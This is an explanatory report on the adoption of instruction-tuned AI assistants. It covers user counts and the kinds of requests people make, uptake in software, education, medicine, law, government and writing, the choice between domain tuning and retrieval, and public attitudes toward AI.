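| Assistant | Monthly users | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Meta, May 2025 |
| Gemini | 900 million | Google, May 2026 |
| Gemini | 662 million | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
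| Claude | 245 million | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
| Grok | 117 million | SpaceX's share-sale filing, March 2026 |

The two Gemini figures cover the same month, so the counting method can change a total by a third. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, put ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users that May. Adding up the rows would not give the number of people who use assistants, because many people use more than one.

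ChatGPT has gained users but lost market share. The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026).

### Who uses them

Surveys are better than company totals for estimating what share of a population uses these models. Bick and colleagues, whom Chatterji and colleagues cite, found that 28% of US adults used ChatGPT in late 2024. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 34% said they had ever used it. The share was 58% among adults under 30 and 10% among those 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

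In the European Union, Eurostat found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI tools in 2025, with national shares ranging from 17.8% in Romania to 48.4% in Denmark. Survey results depend a lot on how the question is worded. When the Reuters Institute surveyed six countries in 2025, 61% of people had used such a tool at least once, but only 34% had done so in the past week. All of these shares are probably higher today, since ChatGPT's number of weekly users has more than tripled since the end of 2024.

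The gap between men and women in ChatGPT use has closed, at least by the rough measure of first names. About 80% of active users in its first few months had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 the figure was 48%. Countries still differ widely. OpenAI lists Pakistan and Bangladesh among the places where use skews most toward people with masculine names, and Brazil and Poland among those where it skews most toward people with feminine names.

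In relative terms, use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in less developed countries. Fast relative growth is easier from a small base, but some gaps between countries have narrowed. David Deming, one of Chatterji's co-authors, told Harvard University (2025) that usage no longer differs much between people in Brazil and the United States. More than half of active users now mainly write to ChatGPT in a language other than English.

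### What people ask for

Chatterji and colleagues used language models to classify the messages so that no person had to read them. They drew about 1.1 million conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and GPT-5 mini then assigned each message to one of 24 categories. The model also received the ten preceding messages, because a request such as "10 more" makes no sense alone. The team used a separate prompt to classify whether each message was likely to be part of somebody's work. They checked the classifiers against human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

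OpenAI now applies the same prompts to a million messages a month and publishes the results as Signals. Rijo (2026) reviewed the October release in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
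| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Practical guidance means advice fitted to the user, such as tutoring or a workout plan. Looking up facts is a separate category. It now accounts for about as many messages as writing, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Data*.

Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number about writing more than tripled. The fall in technical help is partly due to what OpenAI counts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI thinks coding agents are probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but they cite an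 Anthropic study that found it in about a third of work-related conversations with Claude.

Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message per conversation, so a chat with 40 messages had the same chance of selection as a chat with one. The weights they describe correct for daily volume but not for conversation length. The study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, which is an underestimate if people who confide in ChatGPT have longer conversations.

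Outside researchers can check some of this by asking people to donate their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that most use is not for work. But the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, without asking for information or a task, had grown to roughly a fifth or more, compared with 11% of messages in OpenAI's study. The gap could be because the participants were online gig workers, or because the researchers classified whole conversations from their first five exchanges.

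They also grouped the conversations by similarity, without fixed categories, and found uses that OpenAI's list doesn't show, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria. How researchers define a category can affect the results as much as whom they study. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 American adults. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, but a classifier found some health content, including emotional support, in 22%.

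A base model handles most of these requests badly. In about two-thirds of writing messages, for example, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text they supply, and a base model may instead add more text of the same kind.

### Downloads of open models

Company totals leave out people who run open models themselves. Hugging Face, where most developers publish such models, counts downloads, and the tuned version of a popular model usually has more than the base version. This fits the idea that most people want a model that answers, but downloads are a poor measure of use.

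Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so its figures don't measure the number of users. A test server that reloads a model 1,000 times can add 1,000 downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers may add only one. GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, has remained among the most downloaded language models for years, presumably because so many tutorials and automated tests use it. Comparing downloads of base and tuned versions is also misleading because developers often download a base model in order to tune it, and the people who eventually use that copy are using a tuned model.

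### What the order of events can show

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, made InstructGPT the default in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT had a million registered users within five days. These facts alone don't prove that people ignored language models until they were tuned.

Untuned GPT-3 was never easily available to the general public. OpenAI kept a waiting list for its API until November 2021 and charged for use, and its customers were mostly developers. About ten weeks after the waiting list ended, an instruction-tuned version replaced the untuned model as the default. The lack of mass use before 2022 may reflect these restrictions as much as the model's behavior.

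Tuned models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022, but use stayed small until ChatGPT was released, so tuning alone was not enough to cause the spread. Jan Leike told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. He also thought ChatGPT was better aligned with what people wanted, and easier to use because it worked through conversation.

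A free chat page was not enough to make a model popular either. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a free public website for Americans, but it never became as popular as ChatGPT. Meta had trained it for conversation rather than for the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers had been requesting. This is only one case, and the two products differed in many other ways, but it suggests that the quality of the answers mattered as well as access.

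Models without general instruction tuning also attracted many users in products that only needed them to continue text. AI Dungeon, a game in which a model continues the player's story, had more than a million players in 2020. GitHub Copilot, which at first completed programmers' code, reached 1.2 million developers in its trial year. A base model can therefore support a popular product, but each of these products did only one thing. Chatterji and colleagues describe models that have only been pretrained as having "a relatively narrow application".

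Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a company could have made a general assistant from a base model, since a fixed prompt with three example answers made some base models about as good as their tuned counterparts. OpenAI could have added such a prompt to every chat without showing it to users. This would probably have worked less well in 2020, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once and the prompt would have left less room for the conversation. People needed a model that answers requests, and instruction tuning was the most practical way to get one, though not the only way.

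### Tuning against the other causes

Separating the effect of instruction tuning from that of RLHF is harder still, because ChatGPT had both from the start. OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT suggest that both improved the quality of answers, but nobody knows how many fewer people would have come back to a ChatGPT trained on demonstrations alone. Researchers could measure this by giving similar groups free access to the same chat page, running on a base model, a supervised model or a fully trained one. The Allen Institute has published Olmo 3 at each of these stages, so the models for such a test already exist.

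The evidence that price matters is more direct. About 11 in 12 of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and most of them probably would not have subscribed if they had to. Placement matters too. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already used, and by Meta's count the assistant passed a billion monthly users in 20 months. ChatGPT took about 44 months to pass a billion weekly users, according to The News in Data. Both products run on tuned models, so tuning cannot explain the difference.

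Tuning does not explain much of the growth since 2022, because ChatGPT was already tuned when it launched. Rising capability is a better explanation. Chatterji and colleagues tracked groups of users by when they signed up, and found that the earliest group used ChatGPT somewhat less during 2023, then more from late 2024, and by mid-2025 more than ever. They attribute this kind of growth to better models and to people gradually finding new uses for them. New features also increased use. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator, and stayed well above their old level after the initial excitement faded. Fry says that ChatGPT's search-like queries now equal about a fifth of Google's, a use that depends on the model's ability to search the web.

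## How far has use spread in software, education, medicine, law, government and writing?

Use has spread furthest in software, where many developers now hand whole tasks to a model and spend much of their own time checking the results. In the other five fields, many people use models for some drafting, summarizing and searching, but there is little sign that most of these users depend on them.

### Industries compared

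Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. For the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the results. Across six surveys up to early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

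The Bureau counts machine learning and voice recognition as AI, so some firms that answer yes may not use a language model. It has also changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which left out uses like drafting emails, so older figures are much lower. Since October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. The new name doesn't seem to have confused many people, since the national figure went from 24.6% to 24.2% at that point.

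The table compares industries in three surveys. The figures for American firms come from the U.S. Census Bureau's survey ending May 3, 2026, described in its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The health care figure is from Kent Applied's table, and the professional services figure is from the end of 2025. The worker figures come from a Gallup survey of 23,068 employees, reported by HR Grapevine (2025), and count anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. The European figures are Eurostat's, from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

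| Industry | US firms, 2025–26 | US workers, 2025 | EU firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and technology | 39.7% | 76% | over 60% |
| Finance | 33.9% | 58% | – |
| Professional services | about 33% | 57% | 40% |
| Health care | 21.9% | 37% | – |
| Retail | about 14% | 33% | – |
| All industries | 19.8% | 45% | 20.0% |

The order is much the same in each column, but the levels are not comparable, because Eurostat's survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and more than half of American firms have fewer than five.

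Worker surveys give higher figures than firm surveys mainly because firms differ greatly in size. If nine firms with five employees each do not use AI and one firm with 955 employees does, only 10% of firms use it, but 95.5% of workers are at a firm that does. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms and employ 56.2% of workers. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

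Workers also use AI without their employers adopting it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Estimates also depend on the period a survey covers. Someone who tried a chatbot twice last year counts in Gallup's figure but probably not in a survey about the past two weeks.

Some higher figures describe unusual groups of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in a sample from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives Ramp's exact figure as 55.9%, and counts a firm as an adopter if it made any payment for AI that month. Ramp's customers are presumably quicker to buy software than the average business.

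### Access, occasional use and dependence

A worker may have access to a model and never use it. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of executives in which firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labor force. Not every employee at those firms necessarily had access, so at most about 78% of workers could have had it through an employer at the time.

Actual use is lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers surveyed in March 2026 said they had ever used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Of those users, 30% had not used it in the past week and only 24% had used it every day, so about 38% of all workers had used it in the past week and 13% had used it daily. A separate survey of working-age adults, reported in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, gives almost the same weekly figure, 39.2%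 in the second quarter of 2026. By August, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page had daily use at 16%.

Dependence means the work would stop or get noticeably worse if the model disappeared. None of these surveys measures it directly, but hours of use are a better guide than the number of users. In the survey of working-age adults, generative AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them, by workers' own estimates. For a 40-hour week, that is about two and a half hours assisted and 53 minutes saved, averaged over everyone, including non-users. Executives in *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity. So the typical workplace used AI occasionally in early 2026.

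Firms that go further tend to reorganize jobs around the models. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These customers are an enthusiastic sample, however, and Bonney and colleagues found AI-related job cuts at only 2% of firms.

### What people produce with Claude

Surveys cover broad activities, while the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use, classifies conversations. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted the main output of each conversation into more than 30 types. The report covered the chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work.

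| Purpose | Most common outputs |
|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
| Coursework | Documents and reports 21%, explanations 20%, educational materials 11%, academic papers 6% |
| Personal | Explanations 25%, recommendations 22%, documents 6% |

Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of these conversations, but the count excludes Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where much of that work now happens. People also delegate differently in the two kinds of product. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session with the same output had one human prompt.

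The Decoder reported from an earlier edition that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. A task counts if some people in the occupation seem to do it with Claude, even if most of their colleagues never have, so the figure measures how widely Claude is used across occupations, not how heavily each occupation uses it.

### Software

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools every day, about four times the rate among all workers in the Census survey the following spring. Anthropic estimates that people in computing and mathematical jobs, who make up 4% of American employees, account for roughly 30% of Claude's use. They ask models to write functions, find bugs, write tests and explain unfamiliar code. Increasingly, they also ask models to make a whole change and run the program to see whether it works.

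*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how AI tools affect developers' output, though it tested an older kind of tool, GitHub Copilot. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

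METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on projects they knew well and decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster, which is reason for some skepticism about the hours workers say they save. METR's February 2026 follow-up found a speedup of about 18% for returning developers, although the range of uncertainty included no effect. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which is good evidence that they depended on it and led METR to think the estimate was probably too low.

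Anthropic, an AI company, is the extreme case. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Employees produced more code as they adopted new tools, and the company hired a smaller share of junior technical staff. Anthropic has strong reasons to use its own product heavily, so its experience may preview changes at other software firms or may be a special case.

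Checking agents' output is now the main obstacle. An agent can write code faster than a person can read it, and unread code may have security holes or reflect misunderstandings that tests do not catch. Non-programmers also have this problem. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

### Education

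Education is among the leading industries in AI use in the Census survey, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. But the survey covers only businesses, so it includes private schools and training companies and leaves out public schools. In RAND's surveys, which are a better guide, 54% of American students and 53% of teachers of English, mathematics and science said they used AI for school in 2025. In the European Union, roughly 40% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI for learning.

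Students ask models for explanations, summaries and drafts of assignments, and teachers ask for lesson plans, quizzes and feedback on student work. It is unclear whether this helps people learn, because three randomized trials from 2026 produced three different results.

| Setting | What students received | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor | Math scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
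| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Courses of 30 instructors at a US university | Access to an AI tutor | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves the same student down to about the 36th. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) equates the gain there to more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between students even as it raised the average.

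How students used the tutors probably explains much of the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so students spent time with the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that students in Tennessee seldom opened it. A trial that measures the effect of access averages over everyone who had it. If one student in ten used a tutor and gained 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain would be 0.03. The Tennessee result is therefore good evidence about what happens when a school just makes a tutor available, but weak evidence about how a tutor affects a student who uses it.

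In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sections of the same course at the university and found a fall in grades that low use cannot explain. Grades may have fallen because students let the tutor do work they would have learned from. Bastani and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

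The studies also measured different outcomes. A mathematics test soon after eight weeks of mathematics practice is likely to detect a gain, whereas a final grade also reflects attendance, essays and an instructor's standards. The students in the two school trials also had very different alternatives, and an hour with a patient tutor presumably adds more where teachers and textbooks are scarce. Because Google was testing its own product, the Sierra Leone result would be more convincing if someone else repeated it.

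The main obstacle is that students learn least from a model when they ask it for the answer, which is also the easiest way to use it. Schools can schedule supervised sessions or choose software that withholds answers, but students can still open an ordinary chatbot at home.

### Medicine

In the Census survey period ending November 1, 2026, 25.3% of health care and social assistance businesses had used AI, almost the same as the national rate. According to Kent Applied, AI was about half as common in nursing homes and other residential care as in doctors' offices and outpatient clinics. Use was already higher among doctors in 2024, when 66% told an American Medical Association survey that they used some kind of AI in their work, up from 38% the year before. They most often used it for paperwork, such as visit notes and billing codes. Products called ambient scribes now listen to an appointment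 and draft the note for the doctor to correct.

Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a more ambitious use in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit. The tool did not interrupt if it found no problem, and showed a red warning if it found a serious one. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. In a sample of records rated by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

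This is stronger evidence than an exam score, because the patients were real and the clinicians were busy. But the physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool may have written better records without giving better care. The number of patients who said they felt better afterward showed no statistically significant difference. OpenAI took part in the study, which tested its own model.

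Penda had to coach clinicians to act on the tool's advice and track how often they left a red warning unresolved, and Korom and colleagues think the benefits depended on this. In medicine, the obstacle is fitting a model into a short appointment so that the clinician notices its good advice and catches its bad advice. Hospitals have to check the output because a false answer can injure someone, and an AI scribe that saves five minutes of typing is hardly worth buying if correcting its notes takes four.

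### Law

Official surveys group lawyers with accountants, engineers and advertising agencies, so they give no separate figure for lawyers. In a 2025 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, 26% of legal organizations said they were using generative AI, up from 14% in 2024. The share is probably much higher by now. Lawyers use models to summarize documents, search for relevant cases, review contracts and draft letters and memos.

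*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 127 law students each did six realistic tasks. For each task, a student had either OpenAI's general-purpose model o1-preview, a legal product called Vincent AI that looks up sources before answering, or no AI. Both tools raised productivity significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent. o1-preview also deepened the students' legal analysis, but it led to some invented material. Students using Vincent produced about as much invented material as students with no AI.

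Invented citations are the most visible obstacle to use in law. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Having the model look up sources reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) found that products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. These products have surely improved since, but a lawyer who signs a brief still has to check every case in it. Checking takes up some of the time saved, and the students in the trial were not submitting their work to a court.

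### Government

The Census business survey can't measure use here either, because it doesn't cover government agencies. The U.S. Government Accountability Office found that generative AI projects at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. This shows that agencies were trying the technology, but not how many employees relied on it, since the number of people each project serves can vary widely. Civil servants mostly use models as other office workers do, to draft letters, summarize reports and meetings, and search internal rules.

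The benefit is hard to measure. In the best-known trial, which began in late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a model inside Word, Outlook and Teams. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But the trial had no control group, and self-reported savings can be far off, as they were for the developers in METR's study.

A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 Copilot licenses, found that employees saved time on written tasks with Copilot but analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Saving 26 minutes a day in short pieces may not raise productivity much if decisions still have to wait for somebody else's approval.

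Agencies hold tax, health and criminal records that they cannot send to just any company's servers, and they must be able to explain decisions about people's benefits or visas. These duties are the main obstacle to using models for more than drafting. In Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026), government leaders say that training, guardrails and experiments led by employees can make everyday use more valuable.

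### Writing

Writing is part of the work in all the other fields. Bonney and colleagues found that in 85% of firms whose workers used generative AI, workers used it to write or edit, more than for any other task. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the words in published text to estimate how much of it was written with a language model's help.

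Their method relies on the fact that models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences in press releases from before ChatGPT and in 6% of sentences when a model writes press releases. If it now appears in 2% of sentences, the share of model-assisted text, α, should satisfy

(1 − α) × 1% + α × 6% = 2%

which gives α = 20%. One word is a poor guide, because fashions and topics change, so Liang and colleagues used many words at once. They chose the α that makes the observed sentences most probable, by maximizing

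Σ log[(1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α Q(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is the set of words in sentence i, P is its probability under the word frequencies of human text, and Q is its probability under those of model-written text. When they tested this on mixtures of known human and model text, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the truth.

| Text | Estimated model-assisted share, late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | up to 24% |
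| Consumer complaints about financial companies | about 18% |
| United Nations press releases | nearly 14% |
| Job postings by small firms | just under 10% |
| Abstracts of computer science papers | up to 22% |

The last row comes from a companion study, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), which also found lower shares in mathematics.

These estimates describe whole collections and cannot be used to identify which complaints came from a model. A share of 24% could mean that about a quarter of press releases are entirely model-written or that most contain a few model-written sentences. The method also misses light editing, such as corrected grammar, which leaves most words unchanged.

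More seriously, the estimate depends on models' word choices staying the same. In the example, suppose a newer model uses the word in only 3.5% of sentences. If 20% of the text is still model-assisted, the word will appear in 1.5% of sentences, and a researcher still assuming 6% will put the share at 10%. People can cause the same error by deleting words known as signs of AI. They can also cause the opposite error by adopting words that models use often in their own writing. Liang and colleagues found that growth leveled off in 2024, and they acknowledge that this could mean adoption had slowed or models had become harder to detect. The figures are therefore probably too low for today.

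*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals. They did writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised graders' ratings of quality by 18%. Weaker writers gained the most. The tasks were short and needed little knowledge of a particular company, which is the kind of task a general model does best.

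Readers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of care. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that complex writing used to go with better papers, but the relationship reversed among papers written with a model's help. Editors and employers who used to screen submissions by the quality of the writing need another test.

### Fitting a general model to a field

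A company can fit a general model to its field by continuing instruction tuning on pairs from that field, such as medical questions with doctors' answers or contracts with their important clauses, which changes the model's parameters. It can also change the model's input by writing a detailed prompt, often with documents chosen for each request. Adding documents this way is called retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the company's documents into passages, finds those most relevant to the user's question, and puts them in the prompt so that the model can answer from them and cite them.

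A general model has outscored one tuned for medicine on medical exam questions, though tuning on specialist data looked essential at first. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further medical tuning, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, published later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical tuning. They included similar solved questions in the prompt, had the model reason before answering, and took a vote over several attempts with the options in different orders.

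In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. This isolates the effect of the medical tuning, which comparing two companies' models does not. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. Earlier studies had often used the same prompt for both models, which can favor the medical one. Most of the models Jeong and colleagues tested were small by current standards, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

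General models also overtook specialized ones in law and, on some tasks, in finance. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, worked with OpenAI on a model trained on American case law. In 2025 Harvey reported that several general models had overtaken its original system on its own benchmark, and it began offering models from Anthropic and Google. In finance, Bloomberg pretrained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch rather than tuning an existing one, using data that was about half financial text. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 was far better than Bloomberg's model at answering questions about financial reports, although a much simpler model trained for the purpose still beat GPT-4 at picking out names in credit agreements.

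Retrieval has held up better because it supplies information that even a more capable model lacks, such as the contents of a particular patient's chart or a court's decision from last week. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, call it the default for companies that need answers about documents the model was not trained on. They also point out that reliability then depends on the search, since a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. Updating a document is also quicker and safer than retraining, because tuning on unfamiliar facts can increase false answers.

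Further tuning is still a good choice for a narrow task that a company does millions of times, such as sorting insurance claims, where a small model can match a large one at a fraction of the cost. It also suits a hospital or government agency that must keep its records on site and can only run models that fit on its own machines. If the model has to know a firm's current contracts or a patient's latest results, the organization will also need retrieval.

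## What does the public think of these models, and do the models change what people think?

Americans became more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Young adults, who use chatbots the most, were the last to become more worried, but they are now as worried as older adults. It is hard to tell whether using chatbots contributed to this. Models can shift people's opinions in one conversation when someone instructs them to argue a case, but most of the shift in political opinion fades within months, and few ordinary conversations give a model an opportunity to persuade anyone.

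### Worry about AI since 2021

Most polls ask about "AI" in general, which people may take to include facial recognition and hiring software as well as chatbots. The polls are therefore only a rough guide to what people think of instruction-tuned models.

The clearest trend comes from a question that the Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). For the latest wave, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table combines the results in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) with ChatGPT use from Pew's other surveys.

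| Year | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 44% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the summer of 2023. Concern then stayed level for three years while ChatGPT use more than doubled. Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026, so part of the last increase in use may come from the new wording. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

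According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Gallup's overall figure dipped in the years between 2023 and 2026 while Pew's barely moved, but both pollsters found that young adults have become more negative about AI. Sampling error is unlikely to have produced the same result in two separate surveys with different questions.

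Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year. However, people who have come to dislike AI for other reasons may also become more pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

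### Why use and worry can rise together

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February. About half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. Fewer expected a negative effect on their own lives (31%), and more expected a positive one (23%).

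Users mostly think well of the chatbots they use. Thirty percent of all adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it, or roughly 61% and 10% of users. People can find a chatbot useful and still fear what AI will do. A student may use one to prepare for job interviews while worrying that employers will soon hire fewer graduates, since giving up the chatbot would not save any jobs. A majority of adults under 30 now use chatbots, and a majority are more concerned than excited about AI, so some of the users in that age group must be more concerned than excited.

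Comparing users with non-users does not show how using AI affects people's views. People who already like AI are more likely to try it, so users could be more positive even if using it had no effect. The mix of users also changes over time. Suppose 20% of adults use chatbots and 30% of these users are worried. Then another 30% of adults start using them, and 55% of these new users were already worried. The share of users who are worried rises from 30% to 45%, although nobody has changed their mind.

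Surveying the same people over time gives better evidence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and paid more than 3,000 American voters to use it. Over the first four weeks, average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, more than trust in AI generally did. This suggests that people can come to trust a particular assistant more without changing their view of the technology much. But the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so something other than using it may have caused the increase. To settle the question, researchers would have to give a random half of a group of non-users access to a chatbot and survey everyone again months later.

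### Differences between countries

People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more positive about AI than people in Europe and North America, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries. Worldwide, about as many people say AI products and services excite them as say they make them nervous, and many say both. The only sudden change Ipsos found came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, when the share who felt nervous rose from 39% to 52%. Opinions have moved little since.

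Public opinion looks more positive when surveys ask about benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that in many of the countries Ipsos surveys, more people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Agreement varies widely between countries. In 2024, 83% of people in China agreed, compared with 39% in the United States.

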